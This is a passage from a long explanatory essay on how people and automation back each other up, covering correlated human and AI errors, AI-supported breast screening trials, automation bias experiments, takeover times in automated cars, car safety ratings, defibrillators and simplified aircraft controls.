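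This argument against the pilot relies on knowing p. Suppose engineers are 99% sure their automation fails once in a million occasions, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and it fails once in a thousand. The expected failure rate is then about 11 per million. A pilot who recovers from only half of these failures, with the same c as before, lowers the risk to about 6.5 per million. A small doubt about the automation is therefore enough to justify keeping the pilot. But the case for the pilot then depends on how well pilots cope with failures nobody has thought of, and nobody can measure that in advance.

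### When the same cases defeat both

The inequality holds even if the person's failures and the automation's are correlated, as long as r is the person's rescue rate when the automation has failed. The usual mistake is to use the person's success rate from some other situation. Boeing's simulator test, for example, measured how pilots responded to MCAS without the false alarms that accompanied it in service.

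For breast screening, Strigini and colleagues worked out how often the reader and the machine would both fail. Even if the two work separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

(machine's chance of missing × reader's chance of missing) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cancers that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reader, and the pair then misses more cancers than multiplying their separate miss rates would suggest. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. In THERP, an analyst deals with the same problem by judging how closely two people's errors are linked and assigning a dependence level.

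Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the two miss rates and leaves out the covariance. The paper responds to a laboratory safety test whose creators judged AI models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a model does not work alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. For a tired researcher who spots half, the AI reduces the missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

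The objection is a good one, but the 6% needs an assumption that may not hold. Suppose that 20% of hazards are hard to spot, for the person and the AI alike:

| Hazards | Share | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

In these invented figures, the researcher and the AI still have overall accuracies of 80% and 70%, and they still fail independently within each row. Yet they both miss 15% of hazards, so adding the AI lowers the miss rate by only 5 percentage points, from 20% to 15%. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 6%, a reduction of 14 points. With the same two accuracies, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, so a laboratory cannot judge from the accuracies alone whether the AI is worth having.

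Radpour argues that an advisory AI's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses, since a language model does not get tired or grow used to danger. This is convincing for lapses caused by fatigue, which can make a researcher miss easy hazards as well as hard ones. It is less convincing for a hazard missing from the written plan, because neither the researcher nor the AI can see it there. The estimate for the tired researcher may therefore be the more realistic of the two, if a tired researcher pays attention to the AI's warnings.

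The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning and look just as carefully as they did without the AI, and it treats false alarms as friction. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on how people respond, and calls uncritical deference to wrong outputs the most dangerous situation. The paper's main recommendation, that safety tests should measure joint detection and the correlation between errors, is sound. Such tests would provide data to replace the paper's own table.

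People can also misjudge how much a machine's advice overlaps with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already takes the key test results into account. The doctor counts those results twice and becomes too confident. In the paper's mathematical model, advice helps when the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from errors people make in combining it with what they already know.

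When the overlap is low, people benefit even from a weak AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When it is high, people do better without the advice until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, AI alone eventually beats the assisted person if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This agrees with the backstop inequality, although here the result comes from people misusing advice, and the model has no separate term for harmful overrides.

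### What the reader does when the machine is wrong

Because the machine's marks can bias a reader who sees them before deciding, Strigini and colleagues split the reader's chance of missing a cancer in two:

(chance the machine misses × chance the reader then misses) + (chance the machine succeeds × chance the reader still misses)

This is the backstop formula again. The reader's miss rate when the machine has failed is 1 − r, and the miss rate when it has succeeded is c. They illustrate it with invented but realistic figures:

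| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in screening | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |

Altogether, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Suppose the designers can cut the tool's misses to a tenth for either easy or difficult cancers. Improving it on easy cancers, which are nine times as common, lowers the reader's miss rate only to 18.7%, while improving it on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. This is because a mark hardly affects what readers do with an easy cancer, but makes them much more likely to recall a woman with a difficult one.

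Even with a tool that never missed a cancer, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because readers sometimes dismiss features the tool has correctly marked. Reducing that figure requires a change in the readers. The tool alone misses only about 10% of the cancers in this example, but such tools also mark many harmless features, so nobody could recall women based on the marks alone.

In a recent comparison, the newer version of a commercial AI model did better mostly on cancers that screening was already finding, where improvement is less useful. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that it gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For cancers found only after a normal screening result, the proportion stayed about the same, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

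Experiments outside medicine also show why the reader's two miss rates need to be measured separately. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, with or without seeing its two best answers. When the AI's answer was right, seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI's answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. A study that reported only the average gain would overstate how much the suggestions help people correct the AI.

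Designers also have to decide how readily the machine should raise an alarm. The best setting depends on how the person responds to alarms. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms, but *Systems with Human Monitors*, which treats the person and the machine as two partly correlated detectors, finds that this setting does not give the best performance for the two together.

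### Prompts that helped some readers and hindered others

Strigini's group later tested these ideas on data from an earlier British study of a computer aid for breast screening. In that study, 50 professionals read 180 films, 60 of which showed cancers. Each read every film twice, once with the computer's prompts and once without, in random order. The original researchers found that the prompts had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

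Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out. Using readings made without the computer, they rated each cancer by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled.

The prompts raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra detections in nearly 2,000 readings. They lowered the six best readers' detection rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 89 readings.

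The second result comes from only six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Some of the six may also have ranked highest because of a lucky session without the computer, in which case they would probably have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, because a reader's overall rating was not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught. But the relationship was close to significant (p = 0.08), so luck may still explain part of the result. The mix of films was also artificial, since a third showed cancer, compared with under 1% in real screening.

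Other evidence makes the harm more believable. In further studies by the same group, which included many cancers the tool had failed to mark, radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with the tool than without it. The reanalysis also found the positive covariance that Strigini and colleagues had warned about. The tool marked 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the difficult ones, while the weaker readers caught 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the difficult ones. If readers and tool err independently within each difficulty level, both would miss about 14% of all these cancers, compared with the 8% expected from multiplying their average miss rates.

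Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, think complacency is too simple an explanation for the harm, since the effect can occur even among readers who say they distrust the tool. A reader may stop searching too early, or may see a moderately suspicious spot, wait for the tool's opinion, and dismiss the spot when the tool doesn't mark it, although the same reader working alone would have recalled the woman to be safe. Some may even reverse a decision to recall, which the instructions forbid.

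A more sensitive tool can add to the problem because it usually produces more false marks, and checking them takes time and attention away from the rest of the film. Readers could then do worse even on films the tool marked correctly. Telling them not to rely on the tool would not help with that.

### Screening trials up to 2026

The aid in the British study was an early pattern-recognition program, so the results do not carry over directly to current AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Results in breast screening have been mostly good.

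The main randomised trial, MASAI, included nearly 106,000 women in Sweden. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each film. For the other half, AI scored the risk, sent each film to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of these films went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

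Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The key measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These include the cancers that every safeguard missed and some that grew after the screening.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
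|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit is below the trial's 20% margin, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

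MASAI shows that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's job, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that screening is safe without people. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so its results can't separate the effects of these changes.

Larger studies that did not randomise women found similar results. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were almost the same. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Differences between the groups of women or readers could explain part of these gains.

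One prospective study went further and had no human read low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the French site cancer.fr, cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers' limit. Detection and recalls both increased with conventional digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray.

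The backstop inequality helps explain why leaving low-risk films unread may be reasonable. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 of these films show a cancer that the AI has underrated, and that a radiologist would find one of the two. If the radiologist also recalled 1.5% of the healthy women, as in MASAI, there would be 150 unnecessary recalls for one cancer found. The true number would probably be lower, since these films look less suspicious than most. Whether reading them is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against false alarms and a radiologist's time.

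The clearest data on people overruling AI come from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past films from 45,602 women at two British centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI tool. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, following each centre's usual rules. The final results were about as good as with two human readers, and reading time fell by an estimated 40%. However, arbitrations rose by 53%, so part of the work moved from reading films to resolving disagreements.

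Arbitration removed about 3,900 false recalls that the AI or the first reader had made. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or later developed it. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the future interval cancers. After arbitration, only 9% were still flagged.

In 36 of the 84 cases in which arbitrators overruled the AI and experts had located the cancer, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who checked the mark could reasonably find nothing there. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that a better tool and better explanations of its decisions could save more of these early detections. The readers also knew their decisions would not affect patients, and they might be more cautious in practice.

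The GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept the first readers independent by hiding the AI's output from them. If they decided against a recall and the AI recommended one, a panel of senior readers reviewed the film with the AI's marks. The AI's output therefore could not make the first readers less careful on a particular film, although it could still influence the panel. A much larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is now testing AI as a replacement for the second reader, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

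The backstop can also be a different test. A second reader and an AI tool both depend on the same X-ray, and dense tissue can hide a cancer from both. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI selected women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk seemed high. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". MRI is too expensive to offer to everyone, so the benefit depends on the AI choosing the right women from mammograms that human readers have already cleared.

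## Can a person who has been watching automation take over in time?

Someone who spends most of a shift watching a machine work may become worse at taking over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why, drawing mainly on process plants and partly on flight decks. The backstop formula leaves out this possibility because it treats r, the chance that a person recovers from a failure, as independent of the automation.

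### Bainbridge's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which includes dealing with failures.
2. To deal with a failure, the operator needs practised control skills, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People gain and keep all of these by controlling the process themselves.
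4. Automation takes most of that control away.

The operator therefore gets the hardest jobs with the least preparation.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because operators can also practise in a simulator. Bainbridge accepts this, and infers that the most successful systems, which rarely need their operators, may require the most spending on operator training. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses.

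How much these problems matter depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, Bainbridge considers a manual shutdown workable. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, well-drilled reactions can give the operator more time. The nuclear industry's 30-minute rule fits this reasoning, whereas a car that returns control to its driver on a motorway allows only seconds.

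The paper relies mostly on reasoning and has few data. It argues that watching automation can make an operator worse at taking over: attention fades, skills decay, and the operator loses track of the situation. Later research added excessive trust, which leads people to follow the machine when it is wrong. Experiments can partly separate these effects.

### Lost vigilance

According to laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails.

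*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work done with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment on how an unreliable alarm affects attention. Eighty students used a joystick to track a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events but failed to announce six, which were still visible on the gauges or map. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

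The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, but students who had it still did better overall. The middle row below is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

At these rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five. This assumes all errors are equally serious and that people would not watch a less reliable aid more closely. In a real system, failures might cluster in the most dangerous situations, and the average would then understate the harm.

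Professional training, a short task or both may protect against this effect, which could explain why the pilots in Ephrath and Curry's landing experiment monitored their autopilot so well.

### Excessive trust

When the aid gave one of its six wrong instructions, it might report that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate. The students still followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and 23% of them followed all six. Skitka uses *automation bias* to cover both errors of omission, when people miss something the aid fails to report, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong instructions.

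The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. "Excessive trust" may therefore not be quite the right description. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a problem with the simple remedy of making people check the evidence before they accept the machine's advice. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, and gave 42 of them an aid that diagnosed faults. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Only one of the 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

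Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a log of their mouse clicks would have shown a complete check. But they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can follow bad advice from an automated aid for three reasons: they don't check all the evidence, they see the contradiction but discount it, or they look at the evidence without taking it in. A rule that requires checking addresses only the first. Their second experiment suggests that experience matters more, since seeing the aid fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it succeed.

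### Does a second crew member help?

Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, and the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding a second person made no significant difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

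This is an example of high dependence between two checkers, because both see the same announcement and each may expect the other to verify it. But the students had no equivalent of an airline's cross-checking procedures, and the co-pilot's arithmetic competed for attention, so the result does not show that a second pilot is useless. It suggests that adding a second person is not enough, and that the benefit depends on how the two divide the work.

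The same experiment tested simple remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling participants that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. The students given this explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

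### Lost skill

An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. The first operators of an automated plant may still have skills from the days of manual control, but their successors will not.

In the spacecraft experiment, the students lost their aids after three 40-minute sessions. One version of the aid had carried out the repair and control actions once the student confirmed them. Students who had used it were now slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within range than before they had any aid, while students whose aids had left these actions to them had improved considerably. The aids had no significant effect on how accurately students diagnosed faults once they were working alone again.

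Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this effect weak. Two hours is also too short for an expert to forget a skill, so the experiment mainly shows how missing some practice hurts performance. For airline pilots, Casner's study suggests that thinking skills decline more than hand-flying skills.

The most automated aid was also the best while it worked. Students using it identified a fault in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the other two. A designer choosing between them would have to weigh a small benefit on every fault against a disadvantage that appears only when the aid breaks down.

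### Lost knowledge of the situation

An alert, skilled operator may still not know what the process is doing. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for the current state of the process.

Drivers have to work out what is happening around them in seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews an experiment by Körber and colleagues on how quickly people respond when an automated car requests that they take over. Younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 seconds in medium traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. Drivers probably spent the extra time in denser traffic working out where the other cars were.

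A driver may respond quickly without having understood the situation. Gold and colleagues, whose work Liang and colleagues also review, found that drivers who had seven seconds before reaching a hazard were still poorly aware of their surroundings.

### The driver as a middle case

Car drivers get less training than pilots but more than patients. They have to pass a test, but most then drive for decades without further training, and hardly any rehearse an automation failure.

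Engineers classify driving automation by level. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Level 3 systems have reached the market, and Mostafavi et al. name Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot as examples.

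Level 2 depends on sustained attention, which Bainbridge considered unrealistic when little happens. The evidence from driving is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not, and that findings on mental workload also conflict. Level 3 removes the duty to watch, but it relies on a driver who may have no idea what is happening outside when the request to take over comes.

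### How a safety rating includes the driver

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, makes its assumptions about drivers explicit. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and the hazard's *controllability*. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, defines this as the ability to avoid harm through timely reactions by the people involved, who may include passengers and people near the car.

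The controllability classes run from C0, for hazards that people can generally control, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. Together, the three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the engineering has to be, from A (least) to D (most). A fault that could kill and may occur in everyday driving is rated B if almost any driver could handle it (C1) and D if many could not (C3). Designers can therefore take partial credit for a driver's ability to respond, which they cannot do for an airline crew's.

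The amount of credit is partly a matter of opinion. University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) describes these ratings as subjective assessments by safety engineers and notes that the method treats the driver as integral to controlling the vehicle. The same fault can therefore call for different ratings depending on what the driver is doing. If the steering starts to pull to one side, a driver with both hands on the wheel may correct it almost without thinking, while a driver reading a message may notice only when the car has left its lane.

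*Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, found that the ASIL of some hazards changes with the level of automation. It also treated driver disengagement as possible foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2. This is a better fault model than one that assumes the driver watches the road as the manual instructs.

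*Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) points out that a component with no role in the automation may have to meet stringent requirements when a carmaker installs it in an automated vehicle, although its functions and failures are unchanged. The paper notes that the current method of classifying risk does not account for the influence of automation. Suppliers can reasonably complain that stricter ratings cost money, but if the driver no longer acts as a safeguard, some other part of the car has to make up for it.

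### How long takeovers take

In a typical takeover experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator, often occupied with a phone or tablet, while the car drives itself. The car then issues a takeover request or encounters a problem. Researchers measure the time until the driver makes a deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

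*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table gives the average differences between pairs of conditions within the same study.

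| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available, compared with shorter | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
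| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 seconds |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The first row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time available. They may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so the average does not measure how quickly they could respond if they had to. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers took 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds available and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that takeover times measured under one deadline will hold under another.

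*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, also found that alerts shorten takeovers and longer deadlines lengthen them. But it associated heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, by about 11% per step from free-flowing to heavy, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened them. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis associated urgent requests with times about 37% longer, though the two analyses may have defined urgency differently. Until somebody explains these conflicts, a designer should be cautious about using an average from either analysis to predict how drivers will respond in a new situation.

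Faster takeovers are not always safer, either. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations force people to react both quickly and roughly, so the speed of the response may not have caused the crashes. But a driver who grabs the wheel after one second may have acted before understanding what to do.

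### Designing for the slowest drivers

Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. A deadline equal to the average would leave a large share of drivers without enough time. Liang and colleagues therefore warn against designing around averages, and Zhang and colleagues note that the outliers determine collision risk.

The spread of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report around their average measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions. It leaves out the variation among drivers within each condition, so it does not describe these outliers. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The middle column below shows how many drivers would not yet have responded if their times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data. The last column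 also assumes that one driver in 1,000 has fallen asleep and does not respond at all, a figure invented for illustration.

| Time since the request | Awake drivers yet to respond | All drivers yet to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 30 seconds | Almost none | 0.10% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the situation in the experiment was not urgent and the study was too small to provide much evidence about the far end of the curve. Still, they show that slow drivers and unresponsive drivers need different remedies. Extra time helps slow drivers, but allowing more than about 15 seconds brings almost no further benefit across the group, so the car also needs a way to manage when the driver does not respond.

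Published average takeover times can leave out unresponsive drivers, because a participant who never reacts has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show how much time is safe, partly because accidents may come from cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a sleeping driver.

Researchers have nevertheless suggested deadlines, which range from 5 to 15 seconds in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list. Many studies use 7 seconds. The deadlines vary partly because the researchers had different aims. One team considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If the deadline is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

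The time available also depends on how far ahead the car's sensors can recognise a hazard. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 250 metres in seven seconds and 540 metres in 15. To give the driver 15 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle, the sensors would have to recognise it from more than half a kilometre away, unless the car slows down in the meantime or receives a warning from another source. This is why Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, rather than more work on new kinds of takeover request.

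### What helps

Some improvements are easy to make. Holding a device adds more than a second to the average takeover, while a visual task on a fixed screen adds about 0.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend barring handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. Takeover alerts that use sound or vibration work better than visual alerts alone. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, were associated with takeover times about 15% shorter in the analysis by Sekadakis and Yannis.

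A car could also adjust the deadline to the driver. Liang and colleagues describe a method that bases it on how visually distracted the driver is and how often they have taken over before. A car that detects that the driver is watching a film could request a takeover earlier than if the driver were watching the road. Liang and colleagues consider the method promising, but the relationship they propose between available time and takeover quality is still a hypothesis. Monitoring cannot give the driver more time if the sensors have only just detected the obstacle. It would help more if the car used the results in advance, for example by slowing down when the driver responds slowly to a test prompt.

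Designers can also make failures easier to notice. Bainbridge warns that automation can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously". A car, for example, could report that its steering is working unusually hard to stay in lane before the steering reaches its limit. But Bainbridge thinks adding false failures to keep people alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

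Zhang and colleagues found that a driver's age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice has one of the largest measured effects, with drivers responding about a second faster the second time they take over. A dealer or driving school could provide the first takeover in a simulator. Experiments that ask the same person to take over repeatedly also make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, where the first request may come after months of uneventful driving. The second takeover usually came in the same session or soon afterwards, so the one-second gain is weak evidence of how much benefit remains a year later.

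## How can a device be built to tolerate its user's mistakes?

A driver who takes control two seconds late may still avoid a crash if the car has already begun to brake. The braking makes the delay less dangerous without making the driver more reliable. A device can protect users from their mistakes by taking a decision away from them, making a wrong action impossible, asking them to confirm an unlikely input, limiting the harm a wrong input can do, detecting a mistake afterwards, or helping to reverse it.

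The defences at the start of this list are generally the strongest, because a mistake that users cannot make needs no alarm or repair. But they require the designer to know more. A device that takes over a decision has to make it at least as well as the user would, whereas a cap on the dose works even if the device cannot tell which doses are wrong.

### Taking the decision away

When somebody's heart stops pumping, an electric shock can help only if the heart is in one of a few fast or chaotic rhythms. Most bystanders cannot recognise these, so a public defibrillator (AED) analyses the rhythm for them and advises for or against a shock. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest and follows the machine's spoken instructions.

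Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, compared the decisions of these devices (AEDs) with those of doctors, using recordings from children whom the Paris Fire Brigade had treated. The doctors found a shockable rhythm in 85 of 1,600 recordings. The AEDs detected 76 of these (89.4%) and wrongly advised a shock in 3 of the other 1,515 (0.2%). They detected 71 of 73 cases of the most common shockable rhythm, but only 5 of 12 cases of two rarer ones. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, a study of 285 patients with a median age of 60, found that an AED detected 94.9% of shockable rhythms and was correct at least 99.3% of the time for each type of rhythm that did not need a shock.

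An AED is therefore more likely to miss a rhythm that needs a shock than to advise a shock for one that doesn't. This is a reasonable balance because bystanders cannot tell when the device's advice is wrong, and it often has another chance to detect a rhythm it missed. The 285 patients had 3,506 analyses, or about 12 each. The *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* cites a community trial in which survival doubled when lay volunteers had training in both resuscitation and AED use, and in which nobody received an inappropriate shock.

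But the rescuer still has to place the pads. Omatsu, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, asked 40 students to use an AED on a clothed manikin. Most had taken a basic course. Only 10% placed the front pad correctly, and 55% placed the side pad correctly. Students told to cut the clothes off with scissors placed the pads no better and took a median of 118 seconds to deliver the shock, compared with 91.5 seconds for the others.

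More training may not help much. In *Defibrillation pad placement accuracy among Advanced Life Support instructors*, the instructors placed only a fifth to a third of pads correctly, and their experience made no significant difference. The two studies may have used different criteria, and we can't tell from a manikin how many misplaced pads would have failed to work. Still, if instructors misplace pads, changing the pads looks more promising than adding more training.

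### Making the wrong action impossible

In a conventional light aircraft, the pilot's controls move the control surfaces directly, so a pilot who pulls the nose too high can stall the aircraft. A US rule known as MOSAIC, dated 24 July 2025 (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification; Correction*, 2025), lets manufacturers designate some light aircraft as having *simplified flight controls*. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the pilot of such an aircraft commands a climb, a descent or a change of speed, and automation moves the surfaces and sets the power.

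The text of the rule appears in CustomsMobile's *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls*. It sets three conditions:

- Automation controls the flight path and power, and the pilot can intervene only without primary flight controls.
- The design inherently prevents loss of control "under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input".
- The pilot can quickly and safely discontinue or alter the flight, and cannot easily trigger these functions by accident.

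This goes much further than the rule on airliner cockpits, which requires equipment to help pilots manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. Here the aircraft has to stay under control whatever the pilot does. The FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet* says that pilots at any certificate level may fly these aircraft, but they still need training and an endorsement for the specific model first.

The words "under likely circumstances" in the final rule do not appear in the FAA's original proposal as summarised in the law firm Adams and Reese's *Simplified Flight Controls for Light Sport Aircraft and Beyond*. A manufacturer would find it almost impossible to prevent loss of control in every situation, since no design can cope with every gust or broken part. But the final wording leaves the manufacturer and the FAA to decide what counts as likely. The 737 MAX accidents suggest that a false sensor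 reading should count, because a pilot without primary controls could not counter it by hand. The Air Current reports that the rule's language on simplified controls has caused confusion and uncertainty in the industry.

### Questioning an unlikely input

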